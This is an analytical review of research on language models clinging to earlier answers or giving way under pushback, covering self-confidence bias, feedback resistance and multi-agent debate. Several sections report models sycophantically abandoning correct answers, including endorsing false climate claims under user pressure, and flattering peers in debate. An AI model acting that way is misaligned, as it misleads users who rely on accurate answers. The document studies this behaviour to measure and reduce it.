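Kumaran and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on multiple-choice questions. Later studies have found similar effects more widely, but their results differ on how much the effect depends on who wrote the earlier answer.

A model can be more confident in an answer just because the answer is labelled as its own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six open models multiple-choice questions with an answer already filled in, either in the assistant's turn or in the user's. They asked the models how likely that answer was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, depending on how they asked. They tested all four options of each question, so the models were more confident even in answers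 they would not have chosen.

This gap seems to come from models overrating answers in their own turn rather than trusting users too little, because their confidence matched accuracy better when the answer was in the user's turn. The effect also varied a lot, from 1.5 to 11 points for Llama 3.1 70B. Most of the models' general overconfidence came from post-training, and the chat format added a smaller amount.

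Current commercial models also favour their earlier answers in free-form replies. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 240 short moral stories. Each model wrote a reply that ended in a verdict, "wrong" or "acceptable", and then had to answer again.

The baseline is how often a model would switch if its first answer had no effect on its second. For example, a model that calls an action wrong in 80% of its replies, but happens to say "acceptable" the first time, should switch to "wrong" 80% of the time. When the earlier turn contained only the model's less common verdict, models switched about half as often as the baseline rate. When it also contained a written rationale, they switched about 40% as often.

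When the user expressed the opposite opinion fairly confidently, a rationale reduced the effect of the objection by only 3.1 percentage points compared with a bare verdict. Text that keeps an answer stable when nobody disputes it therefore doesn't necessarily keep it stable when a user objects. Since the moral stories have no agreed right answers, these results can't show whether a model was wrong to keep its answer or to change it.

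Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, had Qwen3.5-27B write a few sentences of reasoning about questions it answered correctly only some of the time. In some runs, the context contained the model's earlier reasoning and answer, followed by a note in which another participant named a different option. The table gives the percentage of answers that the model changed to a wrong one after a wrong note, or to the right one after a correct note.

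| Note | No earlier answer in the context | Own reasoning and answer in the context |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer only | 27.6 | 1.9 |
| Wrong answer with a persuasive argument | 40.2 | 20.5 |
| Correct answer only | 80.2 | 23.3 |
| Correct answer with an explanation | 95.0 | 71.4 |

The third row directly shows a model clinging to a wrong answer despite correct input. The model accepted most bare corrections when its mistaken reasoning was left out of the context, but fewer than a quarter when it was included. Part of the gap comes from answers the model would have corrected anyway, which were 21.4% without its earlier reasoning and 8.5% with it. With these subtracted, the earlier reasoning still reduced the effect of the correction by 40 percentage points. When the correction came with an explanation, the reduction was no longer statistically reliable.

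The source of the reasoning hardly mattered. When Ni presented the same correct text as another participant's solution, it protected the answer about as well as when it was in the model's own turn. This seems to contradict the third test by Kumaran and colleagues, in which attributing the answer to another model removed the bias. Perhaps a worked solution gives the model reasons to trust the answer whoever wrote it, while the only reason to trust a single letter is its source. Ownership may therefore be essential to the bias for bare answers but much less important once a model has written an argument. However, the models and prompts also differed between the studies, and Ni's data on quoted answers without reasoning were too incomplete to settle the question.

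### Commitments that spread

An answer can also affect the answer to a different question. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, placed a "Yes" or "No" in the model's own turn after a question such as "Is chess a sport?", then asked another question about chess. The measure of influence is

$$\kappa(q_1, q_2) = \ell(q_2 \mid \text{Yes}) - \ell(q_2 \mid \text{No})$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the two questions and $\ell$ is the logarithm of the odds of "Yes" against "No" on the second. A positive $\kappa$ means that the first answer pulls the second the same way. The two conversations differ in exactly one token, so that token must cause any difference.

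To trace the influence through the network, Armstrong subtracted the network's internal vector at "No" from its vector at "Yes", then averaged these differences over many questions to get one direction for each layer. Setting the vectors' component in that direction to a constant value across a range of layers left at most 17% of the influence in any of 22 open models. Doing the same with a random direction left at least 75% of it in the models tuned to follow instructions. Later parts of the network used the direction less consistently. In one model, changing only the system prompt reversed the effect of the attention heads that read the direction.

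Some of this influence is reasonable, since a respondent who calls chess a sport has a particular idea of sport, which should affect related answers. Armstrong also didn't compare the effect of the model's own answers with that of identical answers from another speaker. The experiment therefore shows that a one-word answer can affect later ones, but not how much of the effect comes from a bias towards the model's own words.

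The same dependence exists within a single response, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. In an early study of this problem, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with a false claim. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The models had enough knowledge to reject most of the claims, but produced them anyway when the text already contained an answer to justify. Zhang and colleagues called this hallucination snowballing.

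Newer open models show a similar pattern in long factual responses. In Chakrabarti (2026), *Reliability Scales Inversely*, an unsupported claim raised the chance that the next claim would be unsupported, by a factor of 1.08 in Qwen3 0.6B and 1.71 in Qwen3 8B. Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models snowball mistakes faster. A first error did make more difference in the larger model, but that model was still less likely to make a second one. After a supported claim, the chance of an unsupported one was 74% in the smaller model and 29% in the larger. Multiplying by the two factors gives about 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim.

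This pattern could also arise because some parts of a topic are harder than others. Chakrabarti partly addressed this by looking only at responses that mixed supported and unsupported claims. In another test, a stronger model steered word choices between an unsupported claim and the next claim, which prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors. This shows that later errors can be avoided, but not how much the first error contributed to them.

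### Early answers in long conversations

In a long conversation, a model may answer before it has the information it needs. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that models performed substantially worse when they received their instructions over several turns than when they received them all at once. The models often attempted a complete answer early, before they had all the instructions, and then relied too heavily on that attempt as more arrived.

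Models did better in conversations where they first clarified or discussed the task. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* suggests that early attempts contain wrong assumptions, which then conflict with later instructions. This resembles clinging to an answer after a correction, but here the user supplies missing details and may never point out the mistake. The evidence is correlational, and tasks that invite discussion may differ from those that invite an immediate answer.

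The models in that study also gave too much weight to the latest turn and neglected those in the middle, so attachment to early answers is only part of the problem. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the problem to a gap between what users mean and what models understand, not a lack of capability. The two accounts are compatible, since a model that misreads an incomplete request can then build on its own misreading. According to *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), another study found that removing all of a model's earlier turns sometimes does not make the conversation worse, which means that in those cases the turns had added little to what the user's messages already contained.

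A model that has trouble using new information can also look attached to its earlier answer. *DERELAB* (2026) tested default reasoning, in which a conclusion holds unless an exception turns up. GPT-5.1 updated correctly on 97.0% of turns that agreed with its prior answer but on only 3.5% of those that conflicted with it. On a second type of reasoning, about properties that things inherit from their category, the rates were 95.8% and 71.2%. A general attachment to earlier answers should affect both types, so much of the gap in default reasoning probably comes from trouble with exceptions. That gap almost disappeared in a model variant with extended reasoning.

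A model that overrates its own work may also leave errors in place during self-refinement, when it criticises and revises its own output. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) tested criticism and revision separately by attributing the same answer either to the model itself or to another model. Across 40 versions of various models, ratings averaged 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when the answer was labelled as the model's own. But in the 34 versions with comparable data on revision, the models corrected every wrong answer under both labels. This suggests that a model can rate its own answer slightly too highly and still correct it. However, the errors may have been too easy to reveal a difference, and a label on a short answer is a weaker test than a long draft that the model actually wrote.

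## Correct feedback that fails to change the answer

Models fix many mistakes once someone points them out, but on harder questions some mistakes remain even after repeated feedback from a source that has the right answer. *FEEDBACK FRICTION* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens under nearly ideal conditions.

### Ten rounds of feedback

The experiment uses two models. The solver attempts a problem, and if its answer is wrong, a feedback model comments on the mistake. The feedback model has the correct answer, and a full worked solution where the dataset includes one, but it is instructed to help without revealing the answer. The solver then gets the problem again, with all its earlier attempts and the comments on them. This continues until it answers correctly or ten rounds have passed.

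Jiang and colleagues compared three levels of feedback. The simplest was only a statement that the answer was wrong. For the second, the solver's own model looked at the correct answer and wrote comments for the next attempt. For the most detailed, GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, wrote the comments. A program then searched the comments for the final answer and masked it so that the solver could not copy it.

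The nine tasks were two sets of math problems (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), two sets of trivia questions (TriviaQA and PopQA), three multiple-choice exams (MMLU, MMLU Pro and the graduate-level science test GPQA), and five-digit multiplication in base 10 and base 16. The solvers were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before answering.

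Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. Better feedback greatly improved accuracy. With comments from GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA, 26.7 and 10.6 percentage points higher than with the bare statement. Yet on every task the solvers stayed below what Jiang and colleagues call the target accuracy. The best ones finished 15 to 25 points below it on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the AIME gap is about five to seven problems.

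The target accuracy is the score of an ideal solver that makes full use of all the feedback it gets. It can be lower than 100%, because some of the feedback is wrong or unclear. Jiang and colleagues give no formula, but they refer to their classification of the remaining errors, which suggests this calculation:

$$\text{target} = A + r\,(1 - A)$$

Here $A$ is the solver's accuracy after the last round, and $r$ is the share of its remaining errors that come from resistance to good feedback. If a solver finishes at 80% and three-quarters of its errors come from resistance, the target is 95%. On this reading, the gap below the target restates the count of errors classed as resistance, so neither result is independent evidence for the other.

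OpenAI's o4-mini classified the remaining errors of the two versions of Claude on four of the tasks. It attributed 63% to 65% of the errors on MMLU Pro to resistance to feedback, along with about 72% on TriviaQA, 86% to 100% on GPQA and all of them on AIME. It attributed most of the others to poor feedback. Some of these percentages are based on very few questions. For example, six errors out of seven would give the 86% figure.

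### Rejecting feedback or failing to use it

Because the feedback doesn't include the answer, a solver has to understand the comment, accept it and then work out the rest. It can fail at any of these steps, so failing to solve a problem after repeated feedback doesn't necessarily mean that the solver ignored the feedback.

The classification doesn't separate these steps. O4-mini read the first five rounds and the best available solution, then chose one of six labels. The label for resistance covers any case in which the model "fails to incorporate feedback properly", which could include a solver that follows a hint and then makes a mistake. Another label covers problems too hard for the model, but the published results have only three categories, and Jiang and colleagues don't explain what happened to the problems with that label. Two people checked samples of the labels and agreed with o4-mini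 96% of the time. This suggests that people apply the definition of resistance as o4-mini does, but the definition could still cover failures other than rejecting feedback.

Failures in base-16 multiplication seem to come from inability. No solver got above 20%, although the feedback included the intermediate products and left out only the final sum. In base 10, both versions of Claude became almost perfect even though the feedback hid the intermediate products too. Trouble with unfamiliar arithmetic would explain this difference, but a general unwillingness to accept feedback would not. Jiang and colleagues add that the feedback was worse in base 16, but they found that solvers fell short even of a target lowered to account for this.

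The multiple-choice exams are much better evidence of clinging, because a solver can get the right answer without knowing anything about the subject. GPQA has four options per question, so a solver that never repeats a rejected option must reach the right one by its fourth attempt. Even blind guessing among all four options would miss ten times in a row only about 6% of the time. But Llama 4 Maverick still had about 14% of all GPQA questions wrong after up to ten rounds of being told only that its answer was wrong. Apart from any replies that the scoring program could not read, it must have kept returning to options that the feedback had already ruled out. Jiang and colleagues also found that solvers often stayed with one or two options across their attempts at a multiple-choice question.

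In one example from MMLU, Llama 4 Scout answered that the Third Agricultural Revolution, also known as the Green Revolution, began with wheat, and mentioned the agronomist Norman Borlaug's work. The feedback was that tying the revolution to that one crop was a misstep and that Scout should look for the crop that started it. Scout answered wheat again and gave the same reason. Borlaug's early successes were with wheat, so a well-informed person might also have kept this answer.

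The prompt also omits who wrote the feedback and the fact that the writer had the correct answer. As in the Olympic example, how far a model should move depends on how reliable the source is, and here the solver had to guess. Some reluctance in the first round could therefore be reasonable. The solver's context also accumulated its own wrong answers, so choice-supportive bias may have added to the resistance. Jiang and colleagues did not test a version that hid those answers.

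The researchers tried to stop the solvers from repeating their answers. First they raised the temperature by 0.15 each round, which made less probable tokens more likely to be chosen. The answers became more varied, but few of the new ones were right. Then, while still raising the temperature, they had the solver produce 25 answers per round, discarded any it had already given, and picked one of the rest at random. This worked better on both multiple-choice and open questions, but accuracy stayed below the target on every dataset.

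On a four-option question, this procedure can fail only if all 25 samples repeat options already marked as wrong, or if some samples contain no valid option. The remaining failures on multiple-choice tests therefore suggest that the solver sometimes assigned nearly all of its probability to the rejected options. Discarding old answers is less informative on open questions, because the solver can keep giving new wrong answers.

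A more direct test would give the solver the correct answer. If it then kept its own answer, inability to solve the problem could not be the reason. In the closest comparison, Kortukov and colleagues gave models real documents that contained the answer, and the models kept their wrong answers in at most 6.2% of cases. Their questions were easier and their models older, but the contrast suggests that much of the friction on open problems comes from the work the feedback leaves to the solver.

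### Whether confidence makes a model resist

Jiang and colleagues tested whether overconfidence makes a model harder to correct. They found no link between a solver's confidence and its later improvement on five-digit multiplication, and no consistent pattern on four other datasets. On GPQA the largest gains came at moderate confidence, and on TriviaQA the gains varied erratically. They conclude that overconfidence doesn't explain why models resist correct feedback.

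In the two-turn advice experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, confidence did matter. They described the chance $P$ that a model switches its answer with a curve:

$$P = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-b(x - c)}}$$

where $x$ is the model's initial confidence, $a$ is the highest possible chance of switching, $b$ sets the slope and $c$ is the confidence at which the chance has fallen to half of $a$. A negative $b$ means that more confident models switch less, as Gemma did when its first answer was hidden.

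Part of the disagreement may come from how each study measured confidence. Kumaran and colleagues used the rescaled probability of a single token, "a" or "b". This score separated right answers from wrong ones well: a right answer had the higher score in 88% of random pairs. Jiang and colleagues averaged over all the tokens in the solver's first output:

$$\text{confidence} = \left( p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T \right)^{1/T}$$

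where $p_1$ to $p_T$ are the probabilities of its $T$ tokens. In a long calculation, most tokens are routine. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens, of which 98 are practically certain and two are digits with a probability of 50% each. The chance of writing exactly this solution is 25%, but the formula gives a confidence of 98.6%. The measure isn't useless, since it did predict initial accuracy on the four other datasets, but it could easily miss doubt about the one step that matters.

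Kumaran and colleagues also counted any change of answer, whereas Jiang and colleagues counted only corrections. Kumaran's questions had two options, so changing a wrong answer always gave the right one. In Jiang's study, a solver with low confidence might readily replace one wrong product with another, which would count as no improvement. Confidence could therefore predict whether a model changes its answer without predicting whether the new answer is right.

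The gain in accuracy also depends on how many errors there are to correct. If feedback fixed half of the errors at every level of confidence, accuracy might rise from 90% to 95% on the most confident answers and from 40% to 70% on the least confident. The gains would be 5 and 30 points, even though the solver accepted feedback equally often. Jiang and colleagues mention this problem for MMLU and MMLU Pro, where less confident answers improved more. A better measure would be the proportion of initial errors that a solver corrects at each level of confidence. Multiplication avoids this problem because Llama 4 Scout got only 2.2% right at first, so nearly every answer could be corrected, but the problem of averaging over routine tokens is worst on that task.

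Kumaran and colleagues' result is the more convincing of the two, at least when the question has a short answer and the adviser names an alternative. Jiang and colleagues' evidence is too indirect to rule out overconfidence as a cause.

Jiang and colleagues' other negative results are also limited. They measured how familiar a subject was by Wikipedia page views and found no consistent relation with accuracy after feedback. Jeripity Venkata, using the same measure, found that GPT-5.5 resisted false statements more on well-known subjects. Both findings could be true because familiarity normally strengthens correct answers, and Jiang and colleagues gave feedback only on wrong ones. To test the effect of longer problems, they compared five-digit with six-digit multiplication. The solver improved more on the six-digit problems, but two lengths of one arithmetic task are weak evidence about reasoning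 in general.

Different solvers also did not fail on the same questions. The three Llama models missed 29 GPQA questions between them, but all three missed only two of these. Since at least one similar model could solve most of the questions, difficulty alone is a less likely explanation for the failures on that test. On AIME, the three models missed 14 problems between them, and all three missed five of these.

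### Correct answers that models give up

Jiang and colleagues stopped giving feedback as soon as an answer was right, so their experiment could not show the opposite failure, in which a model abandons a correct answer. Wang, Yue and Sun (2023) had studied that failure two years earlier in *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?*, using GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. They took problems that ChatGPT had solved correctly and gave a wrong solution to a second copy of ChatGPT, which played the user and argued for it. The two copies exchanged arguments for two rounds, with instructions to agree on the correct answer, and ChatGPT failed if they agreed on a wrong one.

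ChatGPT failed in 24.1% of conversations on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 50.5% on PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, and 11.9% on StrategyQA, which tests common sense. Wang and colleagues emphasise higher figures. They ran two conversations per problem, one opened by each side, and counted the problem as a failure if ChatGPT gave way in either. This raises the three rates to 41.6%, 79.2% and 22.8%.

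Who spoke first made a large difference, but the direction varied by task. On the mathematics problems, ChatGPT failed in 36.0% of conversations when it stated its solution first and 12.3% when the user went first. On the logic puzzles, it failed in 37.8% when it went first and 63.2% when the user did.

Wang and colleagues also asked ChatGPT, in a separate prompt, whether the user's solution was correct. When it had rightly rejected the solution, its failure rate in the conversation was only slightly lower. Something about the exchange made it accept an argument that it could identify as wrong. This fits the definition of sycophancy, though a poor ability to follow a dispute over several turns could have the same effect.

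Wang and colleagues also measured confidence a third way, by sampling nine more solutions to each problem and calculating how many reached the correct answer. This measure was only weakly linked to giving way. On the mathematics problems, ChatGPT gave way on 35.1% of those it had solved all nine times, compared with 41.6% overall, and on some other tasks there was no reduction. Nine samples give a coarse measure, because a model that is right 90% of the time will get nine out of nine in 39% of cases. Still, the measure is based on whole answers, so it avoids the problem of routine tokens. The results may differ from those of Kumaran and colleagues because their adviser only named an option, while Wang and colleagues' simulated user argued for one.

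These results are from early 2023, but more recent models still give way when challenged. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), a reprinted UN News article, describes a November 2026 report on AI and climate information by UNESCO and University College London. Researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and finally by presenting fabricated evidence. All 15 gave way, and some even endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

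*AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under this pressure. So "all 15 gave way" means that every model abandoned some correct answers, not that any model abandoned all of them. *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) reports that the models' initial accuracy on established climate facts was 88% to 96%. If it was similar in this test, the models kept more than 60% of their correct answers through every challenge.

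Of the answers that changed, about eight in ten did so at the first disagreement. Combined with the fall in accuracy, this implies that simple disagreement overturned very roughly a quarter of the correct answers, not eight in ten. That is still a serious fault, because merely disagreeing with a well-established fact provides almost no evidence against it. Later challenges overturned fewer answers, but only the more stable answers remained by then, so this doesn't show that fake evidence persuades models less than plain disagreement.

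### Counting changes in both directions

A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score in the climate test, while one that dropped its answer at every objection would have an advantage in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, where every objection is justified. A good result on only one of these tests therefore doesn't show good judgement.

The overall rate of answer changes doesn't measure whether feedback made a model more accurate. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, hears an objection to every answer and changes 24 of them. If it changes 20 wrong answers to right ones and four right answers to wrong ones, it ends with 86 right. If those numbers are reversed, it ends with 54. The rate also includes changes from one wrong answer to another, which don't affect accuracy.

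Separate rates for each direction avoid this problem. Let $A_0$ be the initial accuracy, $s$ the share of right answers that become wrong and $c$ the share of wrong answers that become right. The final accuracy is

$$A_1 = A_0\,(1 - s) + (1 - A_0)\,c$$

Accuracy improves only if $c/s$ is greater than $A_0/(1 - A_0)$, where $c$ is the share of wrong answers the model corrects, $s$ is the share of right answers it changes to wrong ones, and $A_0$ is its initial accuracy. A model that starts at 50% improves if $c$ is greater than $s$. At 90%, $c$ has to be more than nine times $s$, because the model starts with nine times as many right answers as wrong ones.

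Both rates come from Ni's experiment with Qwen3.5-27B, in which another participant named a different option. The table shows the final accuracy calculated from these rates for a model that starts at 50% or 80% accuracy, assuming that every right answer gets a wrong objection and every wrong answer gets a correct one. All figures are percentages.

| Objection | Model's own reasoning and answer | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Final accuracy from 50 | Final accuracy from 80 |
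|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Hidden | 27.6 | 80.2 | 76 | 74 |
| Answer only | Visible | 1.9 | 23.3 | 61 | 83 |
| Answer with an argument | Hidden | 40.2 | 95.0 | 77 | 67 |
| Answer with an argument | Visible | 20.5 | 71.4 | 75 | 78 |

When the objection is a bare answer, showing the model its earlier reasoning lowers its accuracy by 15 points if it starts at 50%, but raises it by 9 points if it starts at 80%. The reasoning makes no difference at a starting accuracy of about 69%. Adding arguments to the objection makes the model more likely to change both wrong answers to right ones and right answers to wrong ones, which is nearly harmless or helpful when it starts at 50% and harmful when it starts at 80%.

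These calculations apply Ni's rates to starting accuracies that the experiment did not test, and a more knowledgeable model would probably also be better at telling good objections from bad. Yielding does less harm than the table implies if users mostly object when the model is wrong, and more if they mostly object to unwelcome facts. Making a model more or less likely to yield to all objections reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Training for balanced persuasion, which rewards a model both for accepting good corrections and for resisting bad ones, is meant to reduce both.

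## Debates between models: holding out and giving in

An objection can also come from another model. In multi-agent debate, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Researchers call each participant an agent, and the agents may be different models or copies of a single one. A typical debate has four steps:

1. Each agent answers the question without seeing any other answer.
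2. Each agent gets the question again, together with its own last answer and the last answers of some or all of the others, usually with their reasoning.
3. It writes a new answer. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a set number of rounds.
4. The most common answer in the last round becomes the group's answer.

Debate was a promising way to correct errors because agents often make different mistakes, even when they are copies of one model, and it can be easier to spot a mistake in someone else's argument than to avoid making it. An early paper, *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang and colleagues, 2023), added that once a model working alone is confident in its first answer, reflecting on it produces no new ideas, even if the answer is wrong. Liang and colleagues called this degeneration of thought.

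Later experiments complicated both ideas by showing that models working alone often change their answers, and that agents in a debate give up right answers as well as wrong ones.

### Obstinacy and conformity

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, define two measures for the simplest kind of debate, in which each agent reads the answer of one peer. Both measures cover only cases where the two agents' last answers differed:

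$$\text{obstinacy} = P(a_t = a_{t-1} \mid a_{t-1} \neq b_{t-1})$$

$$\text{conformity} = P(a_t = b_{t-1} \mid a_{t-1} \neq b_{t-1})$$

Here $a_t$ is the agent's answer in round $t$, and $b_t$ is its peer's. Obstinacy is how often an agent repeats its own last answer, and conformity is how often it adopts its peer's. They can sum to less than 1 because an agent may switch to a third answer. Despite their names, neither is a fault in itself, since obstinacy includes keeping a right answer and conformity includes accepting a correction.

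An agent may keep an answer because it was already more confident in it, or because the prompt identifies that answer as its own. To separate these causes, Choi and colleagues give each possible answer a belief weight $\alpha$. The probability that the agent gives an answer is that answer's weight divided by the total. After reading both answers, the agent adds an identity weight $w_{\text{self}}$ to its own last answer and $w_{\text{peer}}$ to its peer's. If $Z$ is the new total of all the weights, then

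$$\text{obstinacy} = \frac{\alpha_{\text{own}} + w_{\text{self}}}{Z}, \qquad \text{conformity} = \frac{\alpha_{\text{peer}} + w_{\text{peer}}}{Z}$$

and the gap between them splits into two parts:

$$\text{conformity} - \text{obstinacy} = \frac{\alpha_{\text{peer}} - \alpha_{\text{own}}}{Z} + \frac{w_{\text{peer}} - w_{\text{self}}}{Z}$$

The first part comes from what the agent believed before the round, and the second from whose answer is whose.

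Suppose a question has two possible answers, and an agent's belief weights are 3 for its own answer and 2 for its peer's. Its identity weights are 2 for itself and 1 for the peer. Adding the belief and identity weights gives 5 for its own answer and 3 for the peer's, so obstinacy is 5/8 = 0.625 and conformity is 3/8 = 0.375. The gap, conformity minus obstinacy, is −0.25. Belief contributes (2 − 3)/8 = −0.125 and identity contributes (1 − 2)/8 = −0.125, so half of the gap comes from the identity label.

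Choi and colleagues call the second part the identity bias coefficient. They estimate it by running a debate with and without labels and subtracting the gap without labels from the gap with them. A positive coefficient means the labels favour the peer's answer ("sycophancy"), and a negative one means they favour the agent's own ("self-bias"). The subtraction isolates the labels' effect only if removing them leaves $Z$ unchanged.

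### What happens without names

The usual debate prompt introduces one answer as the agent's own most recent opinion and the other as another agent's. Choi and colleagues' remedy, response anonymization, lists both as opinions from agents, in random order. They compared the two prompts in the first round of debates between five copies of the same model, using five open models and four tests: GPQA, GSM8K, the professional medicine questions from MMLU, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text.

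The coefficient was positive in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and test, so the labels usually favoured the peer. Both exceptions involved Mistral 7B. The table gives results for the medical questions and for Mistral on GSM8K.

| Model and test | Conformity with names | Obstinacy with names | Gap with names | Gap without names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, medicine | 0.800 | 0.192 | 0.608 | 0.024 |
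| Qwen2.5 7B, medicine | 0.709 | 0.274 | 0.435 | 0.027 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medicine | 0.618 | 0.382 | 0.236 | 0.036 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medicine | 0.543 | 0.392 | 0.151 | −0.157 |
| Mistral 7B, medicine | 0.404 | 0.486 | −0.082 | −0.067 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 0.233 | 0.535 | −0.302 | −0.157 |

For Qwen2.5 32B, removing the names cut the gap from 0.608 to 0.024, but this doesn't show that the agents had begun to judge answers on their merits. When copies of one model see two unlabelled answers in random order, an agent's own answer doesn't differ systematically from its peer's. The gap should therefore average zero even if the agents choose at random, and Choi and colleagues derive the same expectation from their theoretical model.

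The gaps that remain without names therefore give a rough estimate of chance variation, and the largest two are 0.157. Nine of the 20 coefficients are below 0.157, including both negative ones. The other eleven are all positive, so the tendency to favour the peer is unlikely to be due to chance. Mistral's gap of −0.302 on GSM8K is about twice the size of the largest chance gap, so its attachment to its own answers there may also be real.

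The prompts also differ in more than names. The usual prompt always puts the peer's answer last, then asks for an updated response that considers the other agents' opinions. Some of the apparent deference to peers may come from that order or request. Kumaran and colleagues, by contrast, found that labelling an answer as the model's own made the model less likely to abandon it, so whether the label makes a model keep or abandon its answer may depend on the surrounding wording.

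In one debate between copies of Llama 3.1 8B, an agent switched to its peer's answer even though the peer's argument supported the agent's original one. The case was a baby with persistent diarrhoea after a gut infection. The agent correctly chose B, a temporary inability to digest the sugar in milk. Its peer also blamed the milk sugar in the baby's formula, but answered A, fructose intolerance. With names in the prompt, the first agent worked through the case again, reached B again, cited the peer's point about milk and then answered A. It kept B when the prompt had no names.

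Removing names seems to reduce harmful switches more than helpful ones. For Qwen2.5 32B on the medical questions, it cut switches from a right answer to a peer's wrong one by 64.3%, but switches from a wrong answer to a peer's right one by only 14.9%. Accuracy hardly changed in the three models for which Choi and colleagues report it. One likely reason is that agents switch only where they disagree, and many of these switches may not change the result of a vote.

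The bias grew in the second round of the debate and shrank when the agents had different personas, such as a doctor and a programmer. Choi and colleagues write that it can grow with more peers, but in their test with Qwen2.5 7B, it was smaller with four peers than with one.

Names can be useful when some agents know more than others. In this experiment they were little help in identifying who knew more, because the doctor persona was about as accurate on medical questions as a general assistant. Agents adopted the doctor's answers 52% of the time and the assistant's 64%, and anonymization reduced both rates by a third.

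### Majorities and minorities

When three or more agents debate, an answer can also gain influence because more agents support it. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, studied this with logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth; knaves, who always lie; and spies, who may do either. In each puzzle, four to nine players make statements about one another, and the agents must work out every player's role. In one puzzle with exactly one spy, Rachel says that she and Violet have the same role, Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth, and Olivia says that exactly one of Rachel and Violet is truthful. The solution is that Rachel and Violet are knights, Olivia is a knave, and a fourth player, Peter, is the spy.

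The agents, usually three different models, first propose a role for every player. They then discuss the players one at a time, explaining whom they agree with and why, and each agent revises its whole solution before the next discussion. At the end they vote on each role, and a separate model such as GPT-5 breaks ties. Since every puzzle has one known solution, researchers can check whether each agent's solution became more or less accurate after each discussion.

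Agents that began a discussion in a correct majority ended it with the right role more than 97% of the time, whichever model they used. Those that began in an incorrect majority usually failed to recover. Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up right in 34.4% of such cases, GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in one team, in only 3.6%.

Wu and colleagues conclude that majority pressure suppresses independent correction, but the figures also fit other explanations. An agent in a wrong majority already holds the wrong answer, so when it keeps that answer, it is repeating its own answer as well as siding with the group. A weak model may also keep the wrong answer because it can't solve the puzzle.

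Agents in a minority were better at keeping a right answer than at correcting a wrong one. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards the initial stance when there is no majority pressure. That description is puzzling, because an agent in a minority does face a majority. The difference could also arise without any bias, because an agent that starts out right is more likely to be a strong model with a sound argument, and so has better grounds for keeping its answer.

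Discussions that overturned a wrong majority were uncommon, but they had the strongest positive link with final accuracy on a puzzle. To see what made agents change for the better, Wu and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rate the arguments. Agents that responded sensibly to good arguments ended up right more than 90% of the time. However, DeepSeek-R1 had the correct solution when it rated the arguments, which could have led it to rate those for the right answer more highly.

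*MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025) includes transcripts that show how agents can change their verdicts during a debate. In this fact-checking system, three agents with roles such as "Critic" and "News Author" judge whether a claim is true. In one debate, an agent accepted the claim that the Pilgrims first landed at Plymouth in 1620, but changed its verdict after the other two pointed out that the Pilgrims had first anchored at Provincetown. In another, all three agents initially rejected a badly worded but true claim that two vaccines contain live, weakened viruses. In the second round, the first agent to speak withdrew its objection as too fussy, and the other two followed.

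In a third debate, three agents judged the claim that the Arctic Ocean covers about 14.05 million square kilometres. Their sources gave 14.06 to 14.09 million. Two agents accepted the approximation and the Critic rejected it, and all three kept their verdicts in the second round. Ning and colleagues present this as agents sensibly standing by their views, but it is equally an example of clinging, because the Critic repeated its mistaken objection word for word after reading two good replies.

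### Changes that happen without a debate

An agent that changes its answer in a debate might have changed it even without seeing its peers' responses. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with five copies of GPT-4o, which disagreed on 1,048 of 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions. For 1,040 of those questions, each agent started from its first answer and answered again under three separate conditions: reconsidering alone, seeing only its four peers' answers, and seeing their answers and reasoning. This gave 5,200 agent-question pairs.

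The table sorts the changes by the least information that produced them. The second row includes only agents that had kept their answer when on their own, and the third only those that had also kept it after seeing their peers' answers. In both rows, the agents switched to an answer a peer had given.

| Condition in which the answer changed | Total | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
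|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Seeing peers' reasoning as well | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

In another 1,687 cases the answer never changed, and 143 cases fit none of these groups.

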